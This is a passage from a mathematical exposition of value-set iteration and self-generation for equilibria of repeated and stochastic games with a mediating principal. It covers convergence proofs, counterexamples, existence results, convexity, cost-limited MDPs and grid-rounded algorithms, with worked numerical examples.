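The construction in the proof also gives a procedure for playing the equilibrium. At each step, the principal splits the current target, sends the recommendations, and takes the onward value for what happened as its new target. Gan and Mandal write this as a short recursive program for a single decision-maker. The target has one number for each player, however long the game has lasted. Besides the target and the current state, the principal needs only the value sets, which it computes once in advance.

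The same procedure can be used to query a policy that is too large to write down. To find what the principal would recommend after a particular history of ten steps, the program splits the initial target and looks up the onward value for what happened in the first step, which becomes the next target. It repeats this for each recorded step, then splits the last target to get the distribution over recommendations. This takes eleven splits, however many histories of that length there are.

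There may be several ways to split a target, so the program must choose among them by a fixed rule. Otherwise, two calculations for the same history could give different answers, and the program would not define a single policy.

A more serious difficulty is that storing a target exactly may take more and more digits. Suppose that a lone agent with γ = 2/3 can take a reward of 1 or 0 at every step, so that it can achieve any value from 0 to 3. It takes the reward whenever its target is at least 1. From a target of 3/4, the next targets are

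9/8, 3/16, 9/32, 27/64, 81/128, …

The denominator doubles at every step, so the exact target eventually becomes too long to store. Gan and Mandal deal with this problem by using approximate targets.

### How economists arrived at self-generation

Self-generation came out of work on cartels. In Edward Green and Robert Porter's 1984 model, the public signal is a market price. A low price may mean that a firm has cheated by producing too much, or just that demand was weak.

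Green and Porter started from a particular kind of strategy, in which firms restrict their output until the price falls below a trigger level. The firms then produce the larger, competitive amounts of the one-shot equilibrium for a fixed number of periods before restricting output again. Levin explains that a lower trigger price makes accidental price wars rarer but cheating more attractive, while longer price wars deter cheating but cost the firms more. This approach can find the best strategy of the chosen kind, but cannot show that no other kind would do better.

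In *Optimal Cartel Equilibria with Imperfect Monitoring* (1986), Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti worked with sets of payoffs instead. They split an equilibrium payoff into a current payoff and equilibrium payoffs for the future, a step they called "factorization". This reduced a problem about strategies for the whole future to one about a single period.

The 1986 paper considered equilibria in which all firms use the same strategy after every history. If the firms can also use public lotteries, the equilibrium payoffs form an interval, so finding its two ends is enough. The ends depend on each other because a worse punishment makes a better reward possible, and vice versa. Levin reports that Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin later traced the inefficiency of the price wars to restrictions like this symmetry requirement. With suitable signals and very patient players, asymmetric equilibria can come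 close to efficiency.

Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1990), in *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, extended the approach to a broad class of asymmetric games and made self-generation its central result. They also proved a "bang-bang" property, which means that the players need only extreme points of the equilibrium value set as onward values. An extreme point is one that does not lie strictly between two other points of the set, such as the end of an interval or the corner of a polygon.

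The reason is easy to see with public lotteries. Suppose the available promises are all numbers from 0 to 3, and an equilibrium uses a promise of 2. The players can replace it with a lottery that promises 3 with probability 2/3 and 0 with probability 1/3. The expected promise is still 2, so today's payoffs and incentives do not change. In a model where the public signal varies continuously, the signal can serve as the lottery.

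Using only extreme points would also prevent the growing denominators. An agent with a target of 3/4 could hold one lottery at the start that sets its target to 3 with probability 1/4 and to 0 with probability 3/4. It would then take the reward at every step or never, and its target would not change again. In games with several players, the value set can have infinitely many extreme points, so the principal may still need more and more memory to play an equilibrium exactly.

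## Convergence in the limit

The last section identified V* as the greatest fixed point within the box B, but built it as a union of possibly infinitely many self-generating sets. Value-set iteration is a more practical method that starts from the whole box and applies Φ repeatedly, gradually removing values that no equilibrium can achieve.

### Nested sets

Let V₀ assign the box B to every state, and let Vₖ₊₁ = Φ(Vₖ). Φ maps subsets of B to subsets of B, so V₁ ⊆ V₀. Applying Φ to both sides gives V₂ ⊆ V₁ by monotonicity, and repeating the step gives Vₖ₊₁ ⊆ Vₖ for every k. V* also lies in V₀, and since Φ leaves V* unchanged, applying Φ k times to both sides gives V* ⊆ Vₖ. Therefore

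V* ⊆ … ⊆ V₂ ⊆ V₁ ⊆ V₀

Each round can only discard values, and it never discards an inducible one.

The argument uses only the facts that the starting set contains V* and that Φ maps it into itself. A smaller set with both properties also works. In the cooperation game with g between 2 and 4, no course of play gives a player less than −1 or more than 4, so the iteration can start from [−1, 4] instead of [−6, 6].

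Each iterate Vₖ(s) contains the equilibrium values of a k-step game starting in s, where the principal may choose the final payoffs freely from V₀. This game is the repaired finite game from earlier, with every possible final payoff allowed at once.

If the iteration instead starts from a set inside V*, all later iterates stay inside V* by monotonicity, but they may not cover all of it. In the cooperation game with g = 2, the set {3} becomes {0, 3} after one round, while {0} never changes.

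### A monotone map whose limit is not a fixed point

Tarski's theorem guarantees that a greatest fixed point exists, but not that the iterates approach it. Let V∞(s) be the intersection of all the sets Vₖ(s), which consists of the values that remain after every round. V∞ contains V*, but it might also contain values that are not inducible.

Monotonicity gives one of the two inclusions needed for Φ(V∞) = V∞. Since V∞ ⊆ Vₖ, we have Φ(V∞) ⊆ Φ(Vₖ) = Vₖ₊₁ for every k, and so Φ(V∞) ⊆ V∞. The other inclusion, V∞ ⊆ Φ(V∞), can fail for a monotone map, because a value might have supporting promises in each Vₖ but none that belong to all of the Vₖ.

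Here is a map on sets of numbers for which this happens:

F(X) = { x/2 : x in X, 0 < x ≤ 1 }, together with the number 2 if X contains any number in (0, 1]

The notation (0, 1] means the numbers from 0 to 1, including 1 but not 0. F is monotone, because adding numbers to X never removes anything from F(X). Starting from (0, 1] ∪ {2}, the iterates are

(0, 1/2] ∪ {2}, (0, 1/4] ∪ {2}, (0, 1/8] ∪ {2}, …

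The number 2 belongs to every iterate because every iterate contains a small positive number that supports it. But each positive number up to 1 eventually drops out of the iterates, so their intersection is {2}. Since {2} contains nothing that supports 2, F({2}) is empty.

The empty set is the only fixed point of F within the starting set. If a fixed point contained some x in (0, 1], it would also have to contain 2x, 4x and so on, which is impossible because these numbers eventually exceed 1 and so leave (0, 1].

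One remedy is to continue the iteration after infinitely many rounds. *Public Announcements in Strategic Games with Arbitrary Strategy Sets* (2010) defines such a process for operators on complete lattices. It starts from the largest element, applies the operator repeatedly, takes the intersection of all the results so far, and then continues from there. For F, one more round after the intersection gives the empty set, and the process stops. For any monotone map, the process eventually stops at the greatest fixed point, though it may need many such intersections. But no computer can complete the first infinitely many rounds, so justifying an algorithm requires showing that the first intersection is already a fixed point.

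### Closed sets stay closed

F fails because the condition 0 < x holds for every positive number but not for 0, which positive numbers can approach. Suppose we replace 0 < x with 0 ≤ x, let any number in [0, 1] support 2, and start from [0, 1] ∪ {2}. The iterates are then [0, 1/2] ∪ {2}, [0, 1/4] ∪ {2} and so on. Their intersection is {0, 2}, which the new map leaves unchanged because 0 now supports 2.

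The missing condition is that the map takes closed sets to closed sets. A set is closed if it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members. F violates this condition because it maps the closed set [0, 1] to (0, 1/2] ∪ {2}, which does not contain its limit point 0.

Φ passes. Suppose that every V(s′) is a closed subset of the box, and take a sequence of value vectors v¹, v², … in Φ(V)(s) that converges to some v. We have to show that v is in Φ(V)(s) too. Each vʲ comes with a distribution μʲ over recommendations and onward values wʲ that deliver it. The game has finitely many states and actions, so μʲ and wʲ together form a finite list of numbers, all within fixed bounds. By the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem, any bounded sequence of such lists has a subsequence that converges. Call its limit (μ, w). This limit satisfies every condition in the definition of Φ:

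- The entries of μ are nonnegative and sum to 1, because the same holds for every μʲ.
- Each w(**a**, **c**, s′) lies in V(s′), because V(s′) is closed.
- Both sides of the incentive constraint consist of sums and products of entries of μ and w, so they change continuously. If the left side is at least the right side all along the subsequence, the same is true in the limit.
- The Bellman equation holds in the limit for the same reason, so μ and w deliver v.

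Since V₀ is closed, it follows that every Vₖ is closed.

In *Computing Equilibria of Dynamic Games*, Yeltekin, Cai and Judd (2017) use the same two properties for pure-strategy subgame perfect equilibria of games with states. Their operator is monotone and preserves compactness, so applying it repeatedly to any assignment known to contain the equilibrium values yields its greatest fixed point. They also need the sets to be closed because they punish a deviator with the lowest value available in the next state, and a set that isn't closed may have no lowest value.

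### Why the intersection is a fixed point

Gan and Majumdar complete the proof with a second subsequence. Let v be any element of V∞(s). For every k, v lies in Vₖ₊₁(s) = Φ(Vₖ)(s), so some pair (μᵏ, wᵏ) delivers v, with every onward value in Vₖ. These pairs may differ greatly between rounds; for example, the principal might support v by recommending cooperation in one round and by a lottery in the next. But the pairs are bounded, so again some subsequence converges to a limit (μ, w).

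We need to show that each onward value w(**a**, **c**, s′) lies in V∞(s′). Fix any round K. From the K-th round on, every onward value in the subsequence lies in some Vₖ(s′) with k ≥ K, and so in V_K(s′), because the sets are nested. V_K(s′) is closed, so it also contains the limit w(**a**, **c**, s′). This is true for every K, so w(**a**, **c**, s′) lies in V∞(s′).

The other conditions carry over to the limit as before. So μ and w deliver v with onward values from V∞, which means v is in Φ(V∞)(s). Since v was arbitrary, V∞ ⊆ Φ(V∞).

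V∞ is therefore a bounded self-generating assignment, and all values in such an assignment are inducible, as shown in the last section. Hence V∞ ⊆ V*. The nested sets already imply V* ⊆ V∞, so the two are equal.

With cost limits, Gan and Mandal must check one more detail, because their map restricts only the onward values that the agent reaches with positive probability. This strict inequality does not cause the kind of problem seen in F, because it only determines when a requirement applies, and taking limits can remove requirements but not add them. If an action has positive probability in the limit, it also has positive probability in all late enough terms of the subsequence, so its onward values satisfy the requirement in those terms. If its probability shrinks to 0, the requirement does not apply to it in the limit.

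### What would go wrong with strict incentives

The proof uses weak inequalities in the incentive constraint and the cost limit. If equilibrium instead requires each player to do strictly better by obeying than by deviating, the iteration can fail in the same way as F, as the following game shows.

In the cooperation game with g = 3, cooperation now requires a promise w with 1 + 2w/3 > 3, so w must exceed 3. When the iteration starts from [−1, 4], the k-th set is {0} ∪ (3, 3 + (2/3)^k], and the intersection of these sets is {0}.

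We now add a bystander who loses 1 at every step in which the partners cooperate. Before the partnership begins, the bystander alone chooses whether to call it off, which ends the game with 0 for everyone, or launch it, which gives the bystander 1 immediately. The principal recommends calling it off and threatens to have the partners cooperate if the bystander disobeys.

In every iterate, the partners can still cooperate, and the bystander's onward value can be −3 or lower. Launching is then worth at most 1 + (2/3)(−3) = −1, so the bystander obeys, and the value 0 from calling it off remains in every iterate. But in the intersection the partners can only defect, so the threat is gone and launching is worth 1. Applying Φ to the intersection therefore removes the value 0.

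With the usual weak inequality, a promise of exactly 3 is enough for the partners. That promise belongs to every iterate and to their intersection, and the threat remains available.

### Pointwise and Hausdorff convergence

Gan and Majumdar state their theorem pointwise: every inducible value belongs to all the iterates, and every other value is absent from all iterates after some round. This leaves open how long each non-inducible value takes to disappear, and whether the iterate as a whole is close to V* after some round.

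Pointwise convergence alone does not guarantee convergence in Hausdorff distance. The sets {0} ∪ (3, 3 + (2/3)^k] converge pointwise to {0}, because each number above 3 eventually drops out. But every set contains numbers above 3, so its Hausdorff distance from {0} is greater than 3.

For nested compact sets, the two notions agree. Given any ε > 0, the values in Vₖ(s) that are at least ε away from V*(s) form a compact set for each k, and these sets are nested. If they were all nonempty, we could pick one value from each, and some subsequence of these values would converge. Its limit would belong to every Vₖ(s), and so to V*(s), while being at least ε away from V*(s), which is impossible. So from some round on, all values in Vₖ(s) are within ε of V*(s). The other direction is immediate because V*(s) lies inside Vₖ(s). Since there are finitely many states, we can choose the same round for all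 of them.

If V*(s) is empty, as can happen with cost limits, the same argument shows that Vₖ(s) becomes empty after finitely many rounds. In *An algorithm for two-player repeated games with perfect monitoring*, Abreu and Sannikov (2014) observe this for pure-strategy equilibria, which some repeated games lack.

Sets can also converge in the Hausdorff distance without converging pointwise. Starting from {9}, iteration in the cooperation game with g = 2 gives {0, 7}, {0, 17/3}, {0, 43/9} and so on. The larger value approaches 3, so the sets' Hausdorff distance from {0, 3} shrinks to 0, but none of them contains 3.

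### Starts that do not shrink

The theorem also covers many starting sets that Φ does not map into themselves. Any bounded starting set fits in a large enough box, which Φ maps into itself. By monotonicity, the iterates from the smaller set lie inside the iterates from the box, which shrink to V*. A poorly chosen bounded starting set can therefore make the iteration miss inducible values or cycle, but every value that is not inducible eventually drops out of the iterates permanently.

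If the starting set also contains V*, so does every iterate. Each iterate then lies between V* and the corresponding iterate from the box, so the iterates converge to V* in both senses. For example, {0, 1.5, 3} becomes {0, 2, 3}, then {0, 7/3, 3}, and so on. These sets are not nested, since each has a middle value that the previous one lacked, but the middle value approaches 3.

Boundedness also matters here. If the iteration starts from the set of all real numbers with g = 2, the k-th iterate consists of 0 and all numbers from 3 − (2/3)^(k−1) upward. The intersection of the iterates consists of 0 and all numbers from 3 upward. This set is a fixed point, but it is unbounded and contains many payoffs that the principal would have to postpone forever.

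Abreu and Sannikov use the same trapping argument for a faster algorithm. They credit the convergence of the ordinary iteration to Abreu and colleagues, whose update keeps every payoff pair that some joint action and continuation value can support. Abreu and Sannikov keep at most four points for each joint action, mostly ones that leave some player indifferent between obeying and deviating, and take the convex hull. Their sets therefore lie inside those of the ordinary iteration, but each one need not contain the next.

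The difficult step is to show that the algorithm never discards an equilibrium payoff. Monotonicity does not prove this directly, because the algorithm also updates its threats, and a milder threat can add points as well as remove them. Abreu and Sannikov therefore consider, for each list of threats, the largest bounded set of payoffs that can support itself when those threats are fixed. They show by induction that this set contains all equilibrium payoffs and lies within the current iterate.

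### The cooperation game round by round

As before, a promise w of at least (3/2)(g − 1) supports cooperation worth 1 + 2w/3, and 0 is always available. Start from V₀ = [−1, 4]. For g = 2, the promise must be at least 3/2. Promises from 3/2 to 4 give values from 2 to 11/3, so V₁ = {0} ∪ [2, 11/3]. From then on every promise in the upper interval is large enough. A promise of 3 + e gives a value of 3 + 2e/3, so each round moves both ends of the interval a third of the way towards 3. For every k ≥ 1,

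Vₖ = {0} ∪ [ 3 − (2/3)^(k−1), 3 + (2/3)^k ]

The intersection of the sets Vₖ is {0, 3}, which is V*. Each Vₖ contains an interval around 3, so the iteration never reaches V* in a finite number of rounds. This is why practical versions round the sets to a grid. The Hausdorff distance from V* after k rounds is (2/3)^(k−1), which falls below 0.01 in round 13.

Now raise g to 3.1. Permanent cooperation is worth 3 and defecting is worth 3.1, so V* is {0}. Cooperation requires a promise of at least 3.15, which no equilibrium can deliver but the early iterates still contain:

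| Round | g = 2 | g = 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 to 4 | −1 to 4 |
| 1 | 0, and 2 to 3.667 | 0, and 3.1 to 3.667 |
| 2 | 0, and 2.333 to 3.444 | 0, and 3.1 to 3.444 |
| 3 | 0, and 2.556 to 3.296 | 0, and 3.1 to 3.296 |
| 4 | 0, and 2.704 to 3.198 | 0, and 3.1 to 3.198 |
| 5 | 0, and 2.802 to 3.132 | 0, and 3.1 to 3.132 |
| 6 | 0, and 2.868 to 3.088 | 0 |

Cooperation appears sustainable for the first five rounds. In round 5 the highest value is about 3.132, which is less than the required promise of 3.15, so cooperation is no longer sustainable in round 6. In the corresponding finite game, a final payoff of 4 is large enough to keep the players cooperating for five steps. With six steps to go, cooperating throughout is worth only 3.088, which is less than the 3.1 a player gets by deviating immediately.

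The iteration also works when the players see only a noisy signal. Levin describes it for symmetric equilibria with public lotteries, where each value set is an interval: a very large interval yields a somewhat smaller one, and so on until the process converges to the equilibrium payoffs. In the noisy partnership from earlier, cooperation requires a gap of 15/7 between the promises after a good and a bad signal. Suppose that the current interval runs from a to b. The best the players can do is cooperate, with a promise of b after a good signal and b − 15/7 after a bad one. A bad signal has probability 0.1, so the lower promise costs them (2/3)(0.1)(15/7) = 1/7 on average, and the new upper end is

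1 + (2/3)b − 1/7 = 6/7 + (2/3)b

If a is the current lower end, the new one is (2/3)a, the value of joint defection followed by a. Starting from [−6, 6], the interval shrinks to [−4, 34/7] after one step and converges to [0, 18/7]. The upper limit, 18/7, is the value that the self-supporting pair of promises gave earlier, and the iteration finds it without guessing the pair.

### No rate for all games

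In the cooperation game with g = 2, the error shrinks by a third in every round, as it would for a contraction. No such guarantee covers all games, even if they share a discount factor and a bound on rewards.

Let g = 3 + η for some small η > 0. Cooperation now requires a promise of at least 3 + 3η/2, and the value of cooperating must be at least 3 + η. As before, the highest value after k rounds of cooperation is 3 + (2/3)^k. Cooperation therefore survives in Vₖ exactly as long as (2/3)^k ≥ η, so the last round in which it appears is

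⌊ ln(1/η) / ln(3/2) ⌋

The delay is 5 for η = 0.1, 17 for η = 0.001 and 34 for η = 0.000001. At η = 0 it is infinite, because 3 is then inducible and never disappears. Public lotteries do not shorten the delay, since they add only values below the current highest one.

V* is {0} for every positive η, so the error stays above 3 until cooperation vanishes and then drops to 0 at once. The iteration converges in every game with γ = 2/3 and rewards of at most 4 in absolute value, but no fixed number of rounds brings the error below 1 in all of them. For any N, the game with η = (2/3)^N still has cooperation in round N, and its error is still more than 3.

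A small change between rounds does not show that the set is close to its limit. With η = 0.000001, round 30 moves the upper end of the set by less than 0.000003, yet every positive value in the set is spurious. The iteration takes many rounds to remove these values because permanent cooperation is almost an equilibrium, since a player gains only η by defecting.

Like Sleet and Yeltekin, Yeltekin and colleagues therefore check the error in each game separately by comparing an inner approximation with an outer one. With g = 2, the self-generating set {0, 3} can serve as the inner set, and its distance from Vₖ shows that the iteration is converging. With g = 3.1, the largest possible inner set is {0}, which is still more than 3 away from the outer set in round 5. This gap is a reason not to trust the apparent cooperation.

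## When the value set is nonempty

The convergence proof shows that value-set iteration finds V*, but neither it nor Tarski's theorem shows that V* is nonempty. A principal with no values to promise can't deliver any, so assigning the empty set to every state is a fixed point of Φ in every game. In a game without any equilibrium, it would be the greatest fixed point.

The short formula for the cooperation game does not show this fixed point. It returns {0} even for an empty input, because joint defection ends play and there is no later promise to keep. Φ, however, requires a promise for every state, even states that play will never reach.

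### Existence in a single round

Gan and Majumdar prove that if V(s′) is nonempty for every state s′, then so is Φ(V)(s) for every state s. Their proof gives up all threats. The principal picks one vector w(s′) from each V(s′) and promises it regardless of what it recommended and what the agents did. If the principal has an action of its own, it can fix that too. Agent i's total then depends only on today's joint action:

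uᵢ(**a**) = rᵢ(s, **a**) + γ · Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, **a**) · wᵢ(s′)

With these totals, the incentive constraint becomes

Σ μ(**a**) · uᵢ(**a**) ≥ Σ μ(**a**) · uᵢ(**a**′)

where the sums again run over the joint actions in which agent i hears b. This is the definition of a correlated equilibrium in a one-shot game with payoffs uᵢ. Every one-shot game with finitely many players and actions has one, because by Nash's theorem it has a Nash equilibrium, and the principal can draw each agent's recommendation independently from that. Some μ therefore satisfies the constraint, and the Bellman equation gives a vector in Φ(V)(s).

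In the partnership that never ends, suppose V contains only (3, 3). Promising (3, 3) after every outcome adds 2 to every entry of the payoff table, which leaves the incentives unchanged, so both players defect and the new value is (2, 2). The iteration is backward induction from a final payoff of 3 to each player, and further rounds give (4/3, 4/3), (8/9, 8/9) and so on towards (0, 0), the value of permanent defection.

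*Equilibria for Discounted Stochastic Games* builds an iteration from such promises, also starting from a box of payoff vectors. The next set at each state contains every Nash equilibrium payoff of today's game when each possible next state has a single payoff vector from the current sets. These sets are nested too. But the iteration does not allow threats, so in the never-ending partnership each round multiplies the set by 2/3, and it shrinks to (0, 0). The iteration shows that an equilibrium exists but does not find permanent cooperation.

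### Existence in the limit

Every iterate Vₖ is nonempty because the box is, but this alone does not guarantee that V* is nonempty. Gan and Majumdar give the example of the open intervals (0, 1/k), which are nested and nonempty but have no point in common, because any positive number is larger than 1/k once k is large enough. The sets [k, ∞) are closed but unbounded, and they have no common point either.

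The iterates are closed and bounded, which rules out these cases. Some vector belongs to every Vₖ(s), and so to V*(s), by the compactness argument of the last section. Every state therefore has at least one inducible value.

The theorem of Fink and Takahashi gives the same conclusion more directly, because a stationary Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium. But their theorem solves for equilibrium in all states at once, whereas Gan and Majumdar's proof needs only that equilibria exist in one-shot games.

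The proof is even shorter for repeated games. Levin notes that the Nash equilibrium payoffs of the one-shot game form a self-generating set, since the players can repeat the same equilibrium forever. With several states, there is no single one-shot game to repeat, because today's incentives depend on the values of the next states.

### Convexity

A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. The operator Φ preserves convexity, so algorithms can store the sets as polytopes. The existence proof does not use convexity.

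To see why, let (μ, w) deliver v and (μ′, w′) deliver v′, both from state s and with promises from convex sets. The principal privately tosses a fair coin to choose between the two plans. A single plan has the same effect. It recommends **a** with probability (μ(**a**) + μ′(**a**))/2 and then promises

w″(**a**, **c**, s′) = [ μ(**a**) · w(**a**, **c**, s′) + μ′(**a**) · w′(**a**, **c**, s′) ] / [ μ(**a**) + μ′(**a**) ]

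This promise is a weighted average of two members of V(s′), so it lies in V(s′) by convexity. If neither plan ever recommends **a**, any promise works. Each incentive constraint of the new plan is the average of the corresponding constraints of the old plans, so it holds. The new plan delivers (v + v′)/2. Repeating the argument gives a dense set of points on the segment between v and v′, and closedness gives the remaining points.

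Since the box is convex, all the iterates and their intersection V* are convex too. However, Φ does not make nonconvex sets convex. Suppose the only joint action at s has reward 0 and leads to s′, where V(s′) = {0, 3}. With γ = 2/3, the new set at s is {0, 2}, which is also nonconvex.

### Pure strategies

The one-round proof relies on private draws. Without any randomisation, some one-shot games have no equilibrium, and the value set can be empty.

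Matching pennies, repeated forever with discount factor γ = 2/3, has no pure-strategy equilibrium. In each round, player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the coins match and loses 1 otherwise. Under pure strategies, either player could predict the other's choices and win every round, for a discounted total of 3. An equilibrium would therefore have to give each player at least 3, but their payoffs always sum to 0. The same argument works for every discount factor.

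The iteration takes a few rounds to find this out. It starts from the box in which each player's value lies between −3 and 3. In any pure outcome, one player loses 1 and could win 1 by switching. That player obeys only if the promise for obeying exceeds the punishment by at least 3:

| Round | Harshest punishment | Promise the loser needs | Highest promise available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 0 | 3 |
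| 2 | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 10/3 | 5/3 |

The set becomes empty in round 3 because no available promise is large enough. If γ is below 1/2, it becomes empty in round 1, because even the gap between the best and worst values in the box cannot make up for losing.

A public lottery over pure outcomes does not help, since the loser would still know what the other player is about to do. The principal can instead draw one of the four pairs of choices with equal probability and privately tell each player their own part. A player who hears "heads" then still thinks the other is equally likely to show either side, so both players obey, and V* is {(0, 0)}.

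Abreu and colleagues study pure-strategy equilibria in their 1990 paper, so their setting needs an extra condition to guarantee existence. A pure-strategy Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game, which the cooperation game has, is enough because the players can play that equilibrium in every period.

The condition is not always necessary. Suppose that the two drivers at the crossing meet again and again, and that they must use the same pure strategy after every history, as the firms do in the 1986 cartel model. One round has no such equilibrium: if both yield, each would rather push, and if both push, each would rather yield. With γ = 2/3, however, yielding forever is worth 18 to each driver, and pushing once before yielding forever is worth 12. These two values support each other when a return to 12 punishes every deviation:

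- From 18, a driver who pushes gets 7 + (2/3) · 12 = 15.
- From 12, a driver who yields gets 2 + (2/3) · 12 = 10.

The pair {12, 18} is therefore self-generating. The same scheme works for any γ ≥ 1/3. For smaller γ, no equilibrium of this symmetric kind exists, but the game still has asymmetric equilibria in which one driver always pushes and the other always yields.

### Mixed actions and public lotteries

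If the players randomise independently and have no principal, the existence proof can use Nash's theorem in place of the existence of a one-shot correlated equilibrium. Both steps of the proof still work when there are finitely many states, but the value set may not be convex. In the example of the two people who want to meet, suppose nothing follows the first round. The Nash equilibrium payoffs are (2, 1), (1, 2) and, if both randomise, (2/3, 2/3). The average of the first two, (3/2, 3/2), is not among them, but the players could achieve it by tossing a public coin to choose the meeting place.

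A public lottery can also be part of the existence proof. Nowak's *N–Person Stochastic Games* presents a theorem for games with infinitely many states, in which the players use stationary strategies and observe a new public signal at each step. The proof starts from a guess v of what each state is worth to each player. For any such guess, today's game has a nonempty compact set of Nash equilibria. The aim is to find a guess that matches the equilibrium payoffs it produces.

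Nowak uses a fixed-point theorem that requires a convex set of candidate payoffs for each guess, and therefore takes the convex hull of the Nash equilibrium payoffs in each state. The players can achieve any payoff in this hull by using the signal to select among their equilibria. With m players, they need at most m + 1 equilibria per state.

### Cost limits

In a subprocess-constrained MDP, the value set can be empty even when the agent can randomise freely. The smallest example has one state and one action, with reward 0 and cost 1 at every step. With γ = 2/3 the total cost is 3, so no policy is feasible when the threshold is 2.

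The one-round proof fails here because even an agent's lowest-cost option may exceed the fixed limit on its total cost. An incentive constraint doesn't have this problem, since it only compares the agent's options with one another, and some option is always at least as good as the rest.

The iteration starts with all costs from −3 to 3. Each round turns an onward cost of x into 1 + 2x/3 and discards everything above 2. The lowest remaining cost rises from −3 to −1, 1/3, 11/9 and 49/27. The next value would be about 2.21, which exceeds 2, so the set becomes empty in round 5.

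An empty value set at one state makes an earlier state's set empty only if every action at the earlier state either risks reaching a state with an empty set or breaks the earlier state's own limit. Gan and Mandal avoid infeasible problems in their hardness proof by letting the agent quit at every clause.

### What an empty set proves

Every iterate contains V*, so if Vₖ(s₀) is empty at the start state s₀ for some k, the problem is infeasible, meaning that no policy from s₀ satisfies all the limits. As the last section showed, the exact iteration detects every infeasible problem in finitely many rounds, but it may need many if the limits are only slightly too tight. In the one-action example with a threshold of 2.999, it needs 22 rounds.

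A nonempty iterate does not prove that the agent can achieve the costs in it. For example, after four rounds with a threshold of 2, the set still contains costs from about 1.81 to 2, none of which is achievable.

Gan and Mandal's practical algorithm, which rounds each set outward to a grid, has the same asymmetry. Its final sets still contain V*, so if the set at the start state is empty, the algorithm correctly reports that no exactly feasible policy exists. If that set is nonempty, the algorithm guarantees only a policy that exceeds each limit by at most δ.

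Suppose that the threshold in the one-action example is 2.95, just below the true cost of 3. If the reward error and the slack δ are both 0.3, the formula for the grid spacing gives 0.05. The cost 2.85 then stays in the set at every iteration. One update turns it into 1 + (2/3) · 2.85 = 2.9, which is below the threshold, and rounding outward by 0.05 restores 2.85. The algorithm therefore returns a nonempty set and the only policy available, whose true cost exceeds the threshold by 0.05.

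Any grid spacing below 0.025 would show that this problem is infeasible. More generally, a fine enough grid can detect any infeasible problem. Otherwise there would be a sequence of policies whose violations shrink to 0, and some subsequence would converge to a policy that satisfies every limit exactly, so the problem would be feasible.

Proving exact feasibility requires a bounded self-generating set with a value at the start state. A nonempty set computed on a grid does not prove it, however fine the grid. If the threshold is exactly 3, the single reward-cost pair (0, 3) is enough, because 1 + (2/3) · 3 = 3.

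## Stopping after finitely many iterations

In the cooperation game with g = 2, the exact iteration approaches V* but never reaches it, so a practical algorithm has to stop early. The stopping threshold for MDPs, a change of at most ε(1 − γ), also works for value sets, but the guarantee is weaker because the agents may have a small incentive to disobey.

### Why a small change is not enough

As the game with g = 3.000001 showed, an exact iterate that has almost stopped changing may still be far from V*.

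The principal would also have trouble using such an iterate. Suppose it stops the iteration after k rounds and picks a target from Vₖ. Since Vₖ = Φ(Vₖ₋₁), the promises that support this target lie in Vₖ₋₁ and may not lie in Vₖ. The promises that support those lie in Vₖ₋₂, and so on. After k steps the principal is left with a promise from the starting box, with no further promises to support it.

For example, suppose g = 3.1 and the iteration stops after round 5, when cooperation still appears to be worth between 3.1 and about 3.132. To deliver 3.12 exactly, the principal recommends cooperation and promises 3.18. To keep that promise, it must promise 3.27 at the next step, then 3.405, 3.608 and 3.911. The next promise would be 4.367, which is more than any course of play can give.

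Exact sets are also hard to store. Gan and Majumdar note that the description of Vₖ can grow exponentially with k. They solve both problems by rounding the sets to a grid.

### The rounded operator

Fix a grid spacing ξ > 0, and call a value vector a grid point if each of its entries is a multiple of ξ. Given an assignment V of value sets to states, the rounded operator Φ̂ computes a new set for each state s in four steps:

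1. Apply the exact update to get Φ(V)(s).
2. Widen this set by ξ, adding every vector that differs from some member by at most ξ in each entry. The result is the ξ-neighbourhood of Φ(V)(s).
3. Keep only the grid points.
4. Take their convex hull.

In symbols,

Φ̂(V)(s) = conv( N_ξ(Φ(V)(s)) ∩ G_ξ )

where N_ξ denotes the ξ-neighbourhood, G_ξ is the set of grid points and conv is the convex hull. A finite list of grid points now describes each set.

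Widening stops the rounding from discarding inducible values. In the cooperation game with g = 3, cooperation needs a promise of at least 3. On a coarse grid with ξ = 0.4, the value 3 lies between the grid values 2.8 and 3.2. If the algorithm rounded every value down, the highest value would fall from 4 to 3.6, 3.2 and 2.8, and cooperation would disappear in round 4, although 3 is inducible. Widening keeps the grid values on both sides of 3, and 3.2 is enough to support cooperation.

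If the sets in V are convex, the rounded update lies between the exact one and its neighbourhood:

Φ(V) ⊆ Φ̂(V) ⊆ N_ξ(Φ(V))

For the left inclusion, take any v in Φ(V)(s) and a grid cell that contains it. The cell has sides of length ξ, so each of its corners is within ξ of v in every entry. Steps 2 and 3 therefore keep all the corners, and their convex hull is the whole cell, which contains v.

For the right inclusion, Φ preserves convexity, so Φ(V)(s) and its neighbourhood are both convex. A convex set contains the convex hull of any of its subsets, so step 4 adds nothing outside the neighbourhood. This half of the proof needs convexity because, if Φ(V)(s) were {0, 3}, the hull would fill the gap between the two values.

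Φ̂ is also monotone, because each of its four steps is. A larger input gives a larger exact update, a larger neighbourhood, at least as many grid points and a larger hull.

### Counting the rounds

Gan and Majumdar scale the rewards so that every player's total lies between −1/2 and 1/2, so an error of 0.1 is a tenth of the range. They choose ξ so that 1/2 is a multiple of ξ, and start from a box that extends ξ beyond this range on every side.

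The extra margin ensures that Φ̂ maps the starting box into itself. On the original box, Φ can return an entry of exactly 1/2, which widening would turn into 1/2 + ξ, outside the box. On the larger box, no entry of the exact update exceeds

(1 − γ)/2 + γ(1/2 + ξ) = 1/2 + γξ

Widening raises this to at most 1/2 + γξ + ξ, which is less than 1/2 + 2ξ. The largest multiple of ξ below that is 1/2 + ξ, the edge of the box. The same argument works at the lower end. Gan and Mandal avoid the assumption about 1/2 by starting from the smallest grid-aligned box strictly larger than the range of possible totals.

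The iterates are nested by monotonicity, as they were for Φ. Each iterate is the convex hull of the grid points it contains, so a round that changes anything must remove at least one grid point from some state's set. The starting box contains finitely many grid points, so some round eventually removes none. At that point V = Φ̂(V), and the algorithm stops.

With n agents and a principal, the value vectors have n + 1 entries, and Gan and Majumdar give the bound on the number of rounds as

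|S| · (1/ξ + 2)^(n+1)

where |S| is the number of states. This is slightly too low for their argument, because the starting box has 1/ξ + 3 grid values along each axis. The difference hardly matters in practice.

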